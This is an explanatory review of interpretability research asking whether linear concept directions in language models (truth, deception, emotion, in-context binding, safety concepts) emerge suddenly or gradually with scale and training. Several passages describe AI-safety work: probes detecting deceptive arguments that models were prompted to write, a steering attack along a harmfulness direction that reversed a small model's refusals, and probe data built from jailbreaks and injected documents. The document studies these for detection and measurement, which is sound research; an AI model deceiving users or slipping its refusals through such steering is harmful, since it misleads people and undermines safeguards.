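# Do linear concept representations appear suddenly or gradually as language models grow and train?

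## What is a linear concept representation, and what would count as a sharp onset?

A linear concept representation is a direction in a neural network's internal state along which a concept varies, such as whether a statement is true or whether a review is favourable. Researchers have found many such directions in language models, mostly by training a simple classifier on the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Most of that work examines finished models, so it doesn't show how the directions form, or whether a concept becomes readable suddenly, at some model size or point in training, or gradually.

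Whether a concept becomes readable all at once depends partly on how we define "readable" and "all at once". Both can mean several things, so two researchers can agree on every data point and still reach different answers.

### From activations to a probe

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It has a stack of layers, each of which takes one vector of numbers per token, updates it using the surrounding text, and passes it on. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. The models in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) range in size from 6 layers with activations of 512 numbers to 36 layers with activations of 5,120 numbers.

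A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine what each layer computes, and a model's size is how many it has. Training starts from random weights, and each step changes them slightly after processing a batch of text. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can therefore look for a concept in different-sized models from one family, or in successive checkpoints of a single model.

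A linear probe is a classifier that takes an activation $x$ and computes

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x + b)$$

Here $\theta$ is a vector of the same length as $x$, $b$ is a single number, and the logistic function $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training the probe changes only $\theta$ and $b$, not the language model. If the probe works, $\theta$ is a candidate for the concept direction.

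In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2 models true and false statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]". They recorded the activation at the final punctuation mark, because earlier tests had located information about the whole statement there. Their simplest probe, which needs no optimisation, sets $\theta$ to the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones.

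Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the true statements average (1, 0.5) and the false ones (−1, −0.5), so that $\theta$ = (2, 1) and $b$ = 0. A new statement with activation (0.8, −0.4) scores 2 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2, and $\sigma(1.2)$ is about 0.77, so the probe classifies the statement as true. Marks and Tegmark trained on 80% of the statements and tested on the other 20%. Only the result on the held-out statements counts, because a probe with thousands of adjustable numbers can fit nearly any labelling of a few hundred training sentences.

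### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

The linear representation hypothesis is the expectation that this will work for concept after concept. It has roots in a 2013 finding that, in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". The modern wording comes from Elhage and colleagues (2022) and holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

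They are not impressed by how most of those papers use it. The strong version, that every feature a network uses is a direction, has known counterexamples (several language models lay out the days of the week in a circle). The weak version, that some features are directions, survives any counterexample, because a defender can always reply that the failed feature wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose to repair this by making each claim local. One has to name the model $M$, the location $l$ inside it, the feature $f$, the distribution of test inputs $D$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The feature is then linearly represented if some linear map $W, b$ satisfies

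$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\ell_f\left(W\,\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\right)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

where $\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x)$ is the activation, $y_f(x)$ the correct label and $\ell_f$ a penalty for getting it wrong. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula just means that some linear probe errs on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs.

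A small change in $f$ can determine whether a concept appears to be linearly represented. One example in the survey is a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games, which Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023. Linear probes distinguished black discs from white ones with 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. Someone who tried only the first labelling might have wrongly concluded that the model lacked a linear representation of the board.

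When people say that a model "represents truth linearly", they may be making any of three claims, each stronger than the one before.

In the weakest sense, a concept is linearly represented if it is linearly decodable, meaning that a linear probe predicts it clearly better than a stated baseline on held-out examples of the kind the probe was trained on.

Showing that one direction works across contexts requires more evidence. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, Marks and Tegmark compared the city statements with their negations ("The city of Paris is not in France"). The truth directions for the two sets are opposite in early layers, roughly at right angles further up, and aligned only in later layers. A probe trained on either set alone could therefore classify that set well long before the layers where the two share a truth direction. The test for a shared direction is transfer,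 which means training a probe on one kind of statement and testing it on another. Probes trained only on number comparisons, in both orders ("larger than" and "smaller than"), classified Spanish–English word translations with over 95% accuracy in the 13-billion and 70-billion models.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the direction to produce its output, and testing this requires an intervention. Marks and Tegmark added $\theta$ to the activations of false translation statements in the 13-billion model and measured how far the model's true-or-false output moved towards its output on true statements. With the difference-of-averages direction from city statements and their negations, it moved 85% of the way, and subtracting $\theta$ from true statements moved it 97% of the way to "false". With a direction that logistic regression found in the same data, the figures were 33% and 52%,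 although the two probes classify the translations about equally well. So a good probe score doesn't show that the model uses the direction. Lee and colleagues distinguish the "formation" of a representation from its "use", and whether the two arrive together is an empirical question.

A linear probe can succeed on an untrained network, so even the weakest claim of linear representation needs more care than it usually gets. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) starts from an old mathematical result that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of the input from a wide enough random network, because the network transforms the input in so many different ways. In the paper's simulation, a probe recovered two hidden coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained network once it had about 100 features. The paper proposes also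 predicting the activations from the concept and measuring how much of their variation the concept explains. In the simulation, that share was about 0.2 for wide random networks and 0.99 for a trained network whose training also penalised large weights, although the probe decoded the coordinates perfectly from both.

Their real experiments use image models, not language models. On cartoon scenes with known positions of people and animals, a probe on the vision model DINOv3 explained 88% of the variation in position. A probe on a copy with random weights explained 33%, or 66% with better tuning. In the reverse direction, predicting the representation from the positions explained 18% of the variation in the trained model's representation and 2% in the random copy's. From the small DINOv3 model to the large one, the variation explained rose from 85.5% to 91.4% when predicting positions, but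 fell from 25.7% to 16.9% when predicting the representation. A concept can therefore become easier to read as models grow, even as it takes up less of the representation.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to language. The backward test lowers the score of any concept represented along a low-variance direction, as Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge. The truth of a sentence is probably represented along such a direction, since the same activation must also encode topic, grammar and a prediction of the next word. We could therefore conclude little from a low backward score for truth. The comparison with an untrained network does apply to language, and the checkpoint from step 0 of a training run can serve as that network.

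### Scores, minimal pairs and control tasks

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, depends on the cutoff between "true" and "false". Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. It classifies four of the six correctly with a cutoff of 0.5 and five with a cutoff of 0.35. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a cutoff. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. In this example, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true–false pairs, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

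A probe may score well by detecting something other than the concept. If the harmful sentences in a data set are longer than the harmless ones, for example, it can rely on length. Minimal pairs, which are two sentences that match in everything except the property of interest, guard against this. To probe for moral content, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, paired "She betrayed the woman" with "She greeted the woman". But a probe can tell these apart just by recognising the word "betrayed". A harder set therefore keeps the action and changes a mild word whose moral weight depends on the rest of the sentence. One pair is "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" and the same sentence with "humiliate" in place of "protect". Even on that set, a classifier that uses only single words, without a language model, reaches 63%.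 So Reblitz-Richardson also trains the probe on three of the four sentence constructions and tests it on the fourth, which shares almost none of the telltale words.

A probe may also score well because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can do by memorisation alone. It compares a standard task, labelling each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, with a control task in which each word in the vocabulary has a fixed random label. Because the labels are random, the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network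 used as the probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its accuracy on the real task could come largely from memorisation.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suspect that word identity is easier to access in the first layer. Comparisons between checkpoints or model sizes could plausibly reverse in the same way.

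Later researchers have adapted the control to test for particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from a model's written-out reasoning, where a probe could score well just by picking up how early in the chain an activation comes. One of its controls shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. On average, the real probes' AUROC was higher than the control probes' by 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and by 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That seems too strong, because a wide random network can make a smooth property readable while leaving random labels unreadable. A probe on such a network could be selective even though the network had learned nothing.

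### Pythia and OLMo

To study when a concept appears, researchers need many models that differ as little as possible except in size or training time. Companies rarely release such sets. The most common choice is Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman and colleagues trained models of eight sizes on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens each. They also trained a second set of eight on a version of the text with near-duplicates removed.

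| Pythia model | Parameters outside the embeddings | Layers | Numbers per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19 million | 6 | 512 |
| 160M | 85 million | 12 | 768 |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 1,024 |
| 1.0B | 806 million | 16 | 2,048 |
| 1.4B | 1.2 billion | 24 | 2,048 |
| 2.8B | 2.5 billion | 32 | 2,560 |
| 6.9B | 6.4 billion | 32 | 4,096 |
| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 5,120 |

The embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors, make up most of the parameters in small models, and Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving them out of the count. This affects how sudden a change appears, because the step from the 70M to the 160M model is a factor of 2.3 by the names but 4.5 by the recommended count. The models also differ in more than size. The 1.0B model has fewer layers than the 410M one, and the learning rate falls from the smallest model to the largest. A size sweep also needs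 a rule for choosing which layers to compare, because "the same layer" has no obvious meaning across models with 6 and 36 layers.

Each Pythia model comes with 154 checkpoints: one at the random start, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from there to step 143,000. A thousand steps is about 2.1 billion tokens. Later releases have extended the suite down to 14 million parameters, and *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes nine training runs with different seeds, the random numbers that fix the initial weights and the order of the data. For the model sizes that have them, these repeated runs help researchers tell a property of the model from an accident of one run.

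The other main family is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo 2 has models of 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters (*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, 2026). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and released with all their intermediate checkpoints and data. That is about twenty times as much text as Pythia was trained on, which brings checkpoint studies closer to current practice. OLMo is less useful than Pythia for studying the effect of model size because it has at most four sizes.

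Training time needs to be measured as carefully as model size. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) matches step 1,000 of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with step 2,000 of the 7-billion-parameter one, because both come after about 8.4 billion tokens. A thousand steps of the larger Olmo 3 model therefore cover four times as much text as a thousand steps of any Pythia model, so an onset "at step 1,000" means little until it is converted into tokens. The spacing between checkpoints varies even more. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports a spacing of about 4 billion tokens for the smaller Olmo 3 model and about 210 billion for Apertus-8B, another open model. The first Apertus checkpoint in that study comes after more than two thirds as much text as a full Pythia run uses.

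Researchers also analyze only some of the available checkpoints, since each one takes computing time. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used around 20 checkpoints per model, roughly one every 20 billion tokens, so nine or ten saved Pythia checkpoints would fit into each gap. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used ten checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 billion to about 4 trillion tokens. This spacing puts most of the measurements early in training, when changes are fast.

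### Three senses of "sharp"

In everyday use, a sharp change is a break, where something is absent and then present with nothing in between. No data on language models can show such a break, because models are measured only at certain sizes and training steps. Pythia, for example, has no model between 160M and 410M parameters and no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000. If a measurement is low at one point and high at the next, it could have risen suddenly, steadily or in several steps. The formal definition doesn't help either. It counts a concept as linearly represented once the error is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, so every onset is a jump from "no" to "yes", however smoothly the error falls.

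Reblitz-Richardson follows the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through 37 checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, and counts a layer as encoding a property once probe accuracy reaches 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. Probes for morally loaded words reach that threshold at step 1,000, the first checkpoint after the random start, and Reblitz-Richardson calls this a sharp phase transition. But with no checkpoints in between, the data show only that the rise to 0.6 took at most 1,000 steps, not whether it was sudden or gradual within them.

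There are three things one can test.

A rise is steep if it takes up a small part of the axis. One measure is the fraction of training, or of the range of model sizes, over which the score goes from 10% to 90% of its total rise. This fraction depends on the axis used, so a claim of steepness is incomplete unless it specifies the axis.

Whether a rise is unpredictable depends on what an observer could have forecast. To test this, researchers can fit a curve to results from smaller models or earlier checkpoints, extrapolate it, and check whether results from larger models or later checkpoints fall within the forecast's margin of error. A rise can be steep and still predictable, just as water starts to boil suddenly but at a known temperature.

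A change of kind is a change in the representation itself, rather than just in the probe's score. The probe's direction might turn sharply between two checkpoints, or a direction that worked for one type of sentence might start to work for all of them. Researchers can test for such changes by measuring the angle between successive directions, checking whether a direction transfers to new kinds of sentence, and intervening on the representation. The term "phase transition" properly refers to this kind of change, though authors often use it for a steep change in the score alone.

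A made-up curve shows how these come apart. Let the AUROC of a truth probe at training step $s$ be

$$A(s) = 0.5 + 0.45\,\frac{s^2}{s^2 + 1000^2}$$

The curve starts at chance, reaches the midpoint of its rise at step 1,000 and levels off at 0.95. It goes from 10% to 90% of the rise between steps 333 and 3,000. On a linear axis covering Pythia's 143,000 steps, that interval takes up less than 2% of the width and the rise looks sudden, but on a logarithmic axis starting at step 1, it takes up nearly a fifth of the width and the rise looks gradual.

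The rise is predictable in principle, because early on AUROC's excess over chance roughly quadruples each time the number of training steps doubles, from 0.002 at step 64 to 0.007 at step 128 and 0.028 at step 256. But with 100 true and 100 false test statements, AUROC near chance has a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than all three values, so the rise seems to begin suddenly around step 512. With 10,000 statements of each kind, the standard error drops to 0.004 and the excess at step 256 is clearly detectable. Even then, the early values aren't enough to predict where the rise will stop, since a curve that levels off at an AUROC of 0.6, with its midpoint near step 470, is almost identical up to step 128.

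The curve also doesn't show whether the probe relied on the same feature throughout training, because two different histories could produce exactly this curve on plain city statements. In the first, one truth direction was faintly present from the beginning, and true and false statements moved apart along it. In the second, the probe at first picked up how closely a city and a country are associated, and a truth direction took over later. Association gives the right answer for "Paris is in France" but the wrong one for "Paris is not in France", so testing the same probe on negated statements at every checkpoint would distinguish the two histories. In the first, its AUROC on negated statements would climb from 0.5. In the second, it would fall below 0.5, because the probe would rank those statements backwards, and later rise above 0.5.

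## Which concepts have been found only in models above a certain size?

A threshold size is a model size below which researchers fail to read a concept from a model's activations and above which they succeed. Researchers have reported thresholds, or something like them, for truth, deception, emotion and the pairing of names with tasks in a prompt. The reported sizes range from about 1 billion parameters to somewhere between 13 and 70 billion, so there is no single size at which language models start to represent concepts linearly. Some of these thresholds look less firm given what the researchers compared.

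### Truth

The idea that only larger models have truth directions goes back to Marks and Tegmark, who compared the LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their most striking evidence about model size comes from two sets of 1,980 statements each, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", where x and y are number words between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Replacing "larger" with "smaller" reverses the truth of every statement. A feature that depends only on the two numbers and matches truth in one set, such as whether x exceeds y, is therefore always wrong in the other.

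They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the activations vary most, and plotted both sets of statements together along the top two. PCA doesn't use the true/false labels, so true and false statements separate in such a plot only if truth is one of the largest sources of variation in the data. This is a stricter condition than linear decodability.

In the 7-billion model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true and false statements separated within each set, but along opposite directions, which would happen if the model mainly represented which number was larger. In the 70-billion model, both sets separated along a common direction. Marks and Tegmark concluded that models represent increasingly general abstractions as they grow, from surface features to something like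 truth.

The result for the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, is weaker than it looks, because the model did separate true from false number comparisons when they all used the same wording. In the comments on *How well do truth probes generalise*, a LessWrong forum post, a co-author of the truth study reports that each set of comparisons, plotted alone, looked similar in the 7-billion and 13-billion models. The smaller model failed to show a clear separation only when the sets were plotted together.

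The change also appears at a different model size in transfer tests than in the plots. Probes trained on both number sets transferred well to Spanish–English translations in both the 13-billion and 70-billion models, regardless of probe type. The 13-billion model must therefore already have had a direction that worked for both numbers and vocabulary, although other directions dominated the plot of its number comparisons. In the 7-billion model, probes generalised less well, and the difference-of-averages probe did worse than logistic regression, whereas the two did about equally well in the larger models.

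Even at 13 billion parameters, probes transferred inconsistently between data sets. The LessWrong post covers about 1,500 probes on the chat version of that model, using eight training methods and 18 data sets on subjects from city locations to news topics. Of the probes on the middle and late layers, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy achieved by training directly on the target data set.

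Interventions do differ in their effects between the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, though. Marks and Tegmark pushed false translation statements towards "true" using a difference-of-averages direction. When the direction came from "larger than" statements alone, it moved the output 71% of the way in the 13-billion model and 67% in the 70-billion one. When "smaller than" statements were added to the data, the figure fell to 26% in the 13-billion model but only to 66% in the 70-billion one.

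Marks and Tegmark found the drop surprising because a probe trained on both sets classifies the translations better than one trained on a single set. Judging from the plots, the two sets may separate true from false statements along opposite directions. Pooling them would then cancel most of the difference between the true and false averages, leaving a short vector with little effect. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the directions agree, so this cancellation doesn't occur.

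These results don't show whether the change was sudden, because the two truth directions are opposite at 13 billion parameters and aligned at 70 billion, with no model in between. They could have flipped abruptly at 40 billion or rotated steadily between the two sizes. The 13-billion model suggests that intermediate angles are possible, since its directions for city statements and their negations go from opposite to perpendicular to aligned across its layers. Marks and Tegmark also studied only one family of models, and later studies of more sizes found that truth becomes readable smoothly as models grow.

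### Deception

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports something closer to an ordinary threshold, with probes that fail on small models and work on large ones. The study used four sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. It also used two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained further to reason at length before answering.

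Each model wrote its own deceptive text. The researchers took questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and reduced each to two options. They asked the model for a short persuasive argument for one option and told it that it could put persuasiveness ahead of accuracy. They labeled arguments for the wrong option deceptive and arguments for the right option non-deceptive. For each layer, they trained a logistic regression probe on the activation at the last token.

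According to the paper's abstract, probes performed at chance on 1.5-billion-parameter models, reached 70–80% on models above 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on the reasoning versions. The layer-by-layer results are less clear. Probes scored "under 0.7" on models below 3 billion parameters, 0.8 on the 7- and 14-billion Qwen models, and 0.9 on the 7-billion DeepSeek model. A rise from 50% to 80% would suggest a threshold, but if the smaller models already score around 65%, the increase might be gradual.

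The probes could easily have missed a weak signal in the smallest models, because the test sets may have been small. The only sample size the paper gives is 400 arguments per model, with no breakdown into training and test sets. If the researchers held out a fifth of them, each probe was tested on 80 arguments, and a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

Since every model wrote its own arguments, the probes on different models were also tested on different text. Larger models more often produced what the prompt asked for. Boxo and colleagues classed 66.5% of the responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as deceptive, against 79.2% for the 14-billion-parameter one. If these shares apply to the arguments for wrong options, and the researchers' filter for arguments that didn't follow instructions removed none of the failures, a perfect deception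 detector would agree with the labels on 83% of the small model's arguments and 90% of the large model's. Bad labels could therefore explain a gap of a few points, but not a fall to chance.

A bigger problem is that a small model may not distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. We then wouldn't expect its activations to differ between an honest argument and a deceptive one, even if it represented deception well on questions it could answer. The researchers rated how much each question relied on factual recall and how persuasively each option could be defended, but they don't report selecting questions that each model could answer. The apparent size threshold for representing deception could therefore be the size at which models can answer the questions. One could test this by giving every model the same text, or by keeping only the questions that each model answers correctly.

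Size isn't the only factor here either. The two 7-billion-parameter models differ by about 10 points because the extra training, or the different arguments that resulted from it, made deception easier to read.

Boxo and colleagues also counted how many directions carry the distinction. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. They found about 20 usable directions in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in the 14-billion Qwen and 7-billion DeepSeek models. Probes on the smallest models lost their accuracy quickly. The researchers suspect that the width of the activations is the important factor. If so, the count would partly reflect the fact that wider activations have more directions for a probe to use.

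### Emotion

Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) argue in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* that a model can represent abstract concepts linearly only if its activations are wide enough. They report a divide at about 2,000 numbers per activation.

Their test concept is positive versus negative emotion. The prompts describe small situations, such as a message from a crush or a friend who doesn't turn up, and may not name the feeling. They trained linear probes on the activation at the last layer and last token, then tested them on emotions absent from the probes' training data. The probes were clearly more accurate on models above the divide than on models below it.

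The models came from different families, which makes it hard to attribute the difference to width. In the paper's PCA plots, positive and negative prompts overlap for the narrower models, Qwen0.5B and GPT-XL, but form distinct clusters for the wider ones, Qwen7B and Llama2-7B. Only the two Qwen models allow a comparison within a family, and the larger one has 14 times as many parameters as the smaller, so any change between them could be due to total size or depth as easily as to width.

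In the plots, the divide also falls at 3,000 dimensions instead of 2,000. Both numbers can be right, because a plot of two principal components can leave out a direction that a probe would find. For example, in another experiment in the same paper, harmful and harmless prompts seemed not to separate at all in a plot for Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. When Teo and colleagues added a third principal component, a plane divided the two groups.

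They support their argument with a result from learning theory. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ of a set of classifiers measures how well the best of them can match random labels on $N$ examples, much as a control task does for a single probe. For linear probes on normally distributed activations with $D$ numbers each, they show that, up to a constant factor,

$$\mathfrak{R}_N \lesssim L\sqrt{\frac{D}{N}}$$

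where $L$ is a limit on the length of the probe's vector $\theta$. Doubling the width raises this bound by a factor of about 1.4, whether from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 4,000 to 8,000. So the theory gives no reason to expect a jump at 2,000, or anywhere else. It also concerns what a probe could fit, which is a different matter from what the model represents.

The paper also contains some evidence against a general minimum width. Teo and colleagues applied a known attack to Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a model well below the divide. The attack steers the model along a single direction, the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Under the attack, the model refused 1% of harmful instructions and 91% of harmless ones. The researchers describe the linear separation between safe and harmful prompts as weaker in this model than in larger ones, but the model still has a harmfulness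 direction, since steering with it reversed the refusals. Harmfulness may be an easier concept than emotion, in which case the minimum width, if there is one, differs between concepts.

### In-context binding

The clearest threshold comes from a test of binding, which means keeping track of which word goes with which. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list of six invented pairings, each with an entity and an action word. After some filler tokens, the prompt asked which action word went with one of the entities. The researchers drew new pairs for every trial, so the model couldn't get the answer from its training or from the entity's name alone.

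Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a logistic regression probe on the activation at the end of the question to pick the right action word from a pool of 25. Random guessing would be right 4% of the time. A probe that could detect which six words were in the prompt, but not which one belonged to the entity in question, would be right 16.7% of the time, and they used this stricter figure as their baseline. They probed a fixed middle layer in every model instead of searching for the layer with the best result, so they could have missed a concept that is readable at another layer.

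The test covered checkpoints of five Pythia models. The correlation in the table is a rank correlation, which equals 1 if accuracy rose at every successive checkpoint.

| Pythia model | Checkpoints | Correlation of probe accuracy with training step | Final probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 9 | −0.24 | about baseline (0.167) |
| 410M | 10 | +0.47 (not significant) | about baseline (0.167) |
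| 1.0B | 14 | +0.89 | 0.65–0.71 |
| 1.4B | 7 | +1.00 | 0.65–0.71 |
| 6.9B | 7 | +0.96 | 0.65–0.71 |

As model size increases, accuracy stays at the baseline, jumps to about four times that level, and then stays flat across a sevenfold increase in size. Ravulapalli and Chadha left out the 2.8B model because some of its checkpoints had duplicate weights. This omission matters little because the model would fall in the middle of the upper plateau. A model between 410M and 1.0B would be much more useful, but Pythia doesn't have one.

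Pythia-1.0B has only 16 layers to the 410M model's 24, so extra depth can't explain why binding became readable in the larger model. Its activations are twice as wide, at 2,048 numbers instead of 1,024. Results from other model families make it unlikely that the jump in binding is connected to the divide at 2,000 dimensions that Teo and colleagues report.

These come from *Legible Failures*, an earlier study by the same group (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), which covered 16 models from 410 million to 14 billion parameters. The prompts had eight pairs, which lowers the baseline to 0.125. For each run, the researchers generated 600 trials and used 200 to train the probe, 200 to choose the best layer and 200 for testing. To check whether the probe was reading the pairing, they kept the list the same, asked about each entity in turn, and looked at whether the probe's prediction changed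 accordingly. It did so more often than the baseline in every model except Pythia-410M.

So the failure of the 410M model doesn't depend on the fixed middle layer. Ravulapalli and Chadha report another test of this model, in which accuracy stayed between 0.058 and 0.150 throughout training, below the baseline but above the 0.04 of blind guessing. The activations may therefore carry some information about which words were in the prompt, but not about which word belongs to which entity. In a second implementation, with separate analysis code, the gap between the probe's accuracy and the 410M model's own didn't clearly widen during training. With the same code, the binding could be read from the finished 1.4B model with 0.97 accuracy, well above the 0.65–0.71 in the main sweep, so the height of the upper plateau evidently depends a lot on the method.

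The threshold is lower or absent on an easier version of the task. Ravulapalli and colleagues repeated their measurements with four pairs and no filler on eight models, including four non-Pythia models with between 0.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. The probe beat the baseline of 0.25 on all eight, with accuracies from 0.47 to 0.80, even though the researchers counted only the trials that the model itself got wrong. A probe can therefore read bindings from a model with half a billion parameters. Either the limit at 1 billion is specific to Pythia, or it applies only when there are six or more pairs. The two tests differ in both respects, so they can't distinguish these explanations.

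The newer paper's other model family, OLMo 2, doesn't help answer this question. Ravulapalli and Chadha report final accuracies of 2.33 times the baseline for the 1-billion-parameter model, 1.20 times for the 7-billion one and 1.58 times for the 13-billion one. These figures come from summary files, and the release doesn't include the code behind them, so nobody can check how the researchers chose the layers or built the trials. The 7-billion series also stops after 34 billion tokens. Even with complete records, this family couldn't show a threshold below 1 billion parameters, because its smallest model is that size.

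### How sharp are these thresholds?

Only the binding result is clearly steep. It rises from baseline to plateau between 302 and 806 million parameters, leaving out the embeddings as Pythia's developers recommend. That is less than a quarter of the range from the smallest model to the largest on a logarithmic axis, and 8% on a linear axis. Whether the deception scores rise steeply depends on whether the smallest models are really at chance. The emotion result rises steeply when plotted against width, but differences between the model families could have produced the rise. The truth plots show three different arrangements and have no common score, so their steepness can't be measured.

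Nobody has shown that any of these changes was unpredictable, because none of the researchers tried to forecast a larger model's results from those of smaller ones. Binding comes closest, since someone who had tested only the 160M and 410M models would have seen no improvement between them and had no reason to expect 0.65 at 1.0B. However, a more precise measurement might have detected earlier signs of improvement. With 200 test trials, an accuracy near 0.167 has a standard error of about 0.026, so an early gain of two or three percentage points would be indistinguishable from noise.

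The truth study has the best evidence for a change in kind, because its two directions go from opposite to aligned and the effect of an intervention changes with them, but it can't show that the change was abrupt. The other studies could hardly have detected such a change by comparing directions across models, because activations in small and large models have different numbers of dimensions, so the angle between their directions is undefined. Researchers can instead compare how directions within each model relate to one another, for example whether the direction for "larger than" also works for "smaller than". Nobody has yet done this for deception, emotion or binding with enough model sizes to tell a sudden change from a gradual one.

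## Which concepts become more readable smoothly as models grow?

Some concepts show no threshold across the model sizes tested. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes for six safety concepts on 20 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For every concept and model family, probe error (1 minus AUROC) fell as models grew, and a short formula describes the decline. Studies of other concepts have found less regular trends, and one reports a threshold.

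### Six concepts and two kinds of probe

Most public data sets for safety concepts are too easy to show gradual improvement. Wu and Wei found that a classifier that only counts words and word pairs reaches an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on 14 of them. On half of these, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.90 with 32 labelled examples, which leaves larger models little room to improve.

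They therefore built six data sets of minimal pairs, each with up to a million labelled training examples. The truth set, for example, pairs "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" with the same sentence about the Marine Corps, and the false answer is always the true answer for someone else. In the sycophancy set, a user states one of these facts, true or false, and the assistant agrees either way, so the label depends only on whether the claim is false. The policy set presents the same content twice, once with a rule it breaks and once with a rule it doesn't. The general harm set pairs a harmful request with a nearly identical harmless one, such as printing passable "twenty pound" notes and printing passable "stage money" notes. The last two sets hide such requests inside jailbreaks (text written to make a model comply) and inside documents or emails that an AI agent might read.

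Wu and Wei trained each probe on between 32 and one million labeled examples and tested it on 36,000 held-out examples. They used two kinds of probe. The first is an ordinary linear probe on the last token at a single layer. The second, which they call CC++, computes a linear score at every token from all the layers at once, smooths the scores along the text and takes the highest. The paper's main numbers come from CC++, which isn't strictly a linear probe because it takes a maximum.

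### The size law

Let $E$ be the error of a probe trained on a million labels, and $N$ the size of the model in billions of parameters. For CC++ on the truth set, $E$ fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. When Wu and Wei plotted the logarithm of $E$ against the logarithm of $N$ for the seven Qwen2.5 models, the points lay close to a straight line:

$$\log E = \log A - \alpha \log N$$

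Removing the logarithms gives a power law,

$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

where $A$ is the predicted error at 1 billion parameters and $\alpha$ is the steepness of the fall. The best fit has $A$ = 0.15 and $\alpha$ = 0.22 (0.147 and 0.216 before rounding). Each doubling of model size then multiplies the error by $2^{-0.216}$, or 0.86. To halve the error, one needs a model about 25 times as large.

No model lies more than 0.012 (a tenth of the total fall) from the line, so any jump between neighbouring sizes must be small. The fall also continues through the width of 2,000 numbers per activation, which Teo and colleagues proposed as a minimum for representing abstract concepts. Qwen2.5 crosses that width between its 1.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter models.

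The smooth trend doesn't depend on the more elaborate probe, CC++, because the ordinary linear probe shows it too. Each doubling of model size multiplied the ordinary probe's error by 0.82. That error was 0.08 higher than CC++'s on the smallest model and within 0.005 of it on the two largest.

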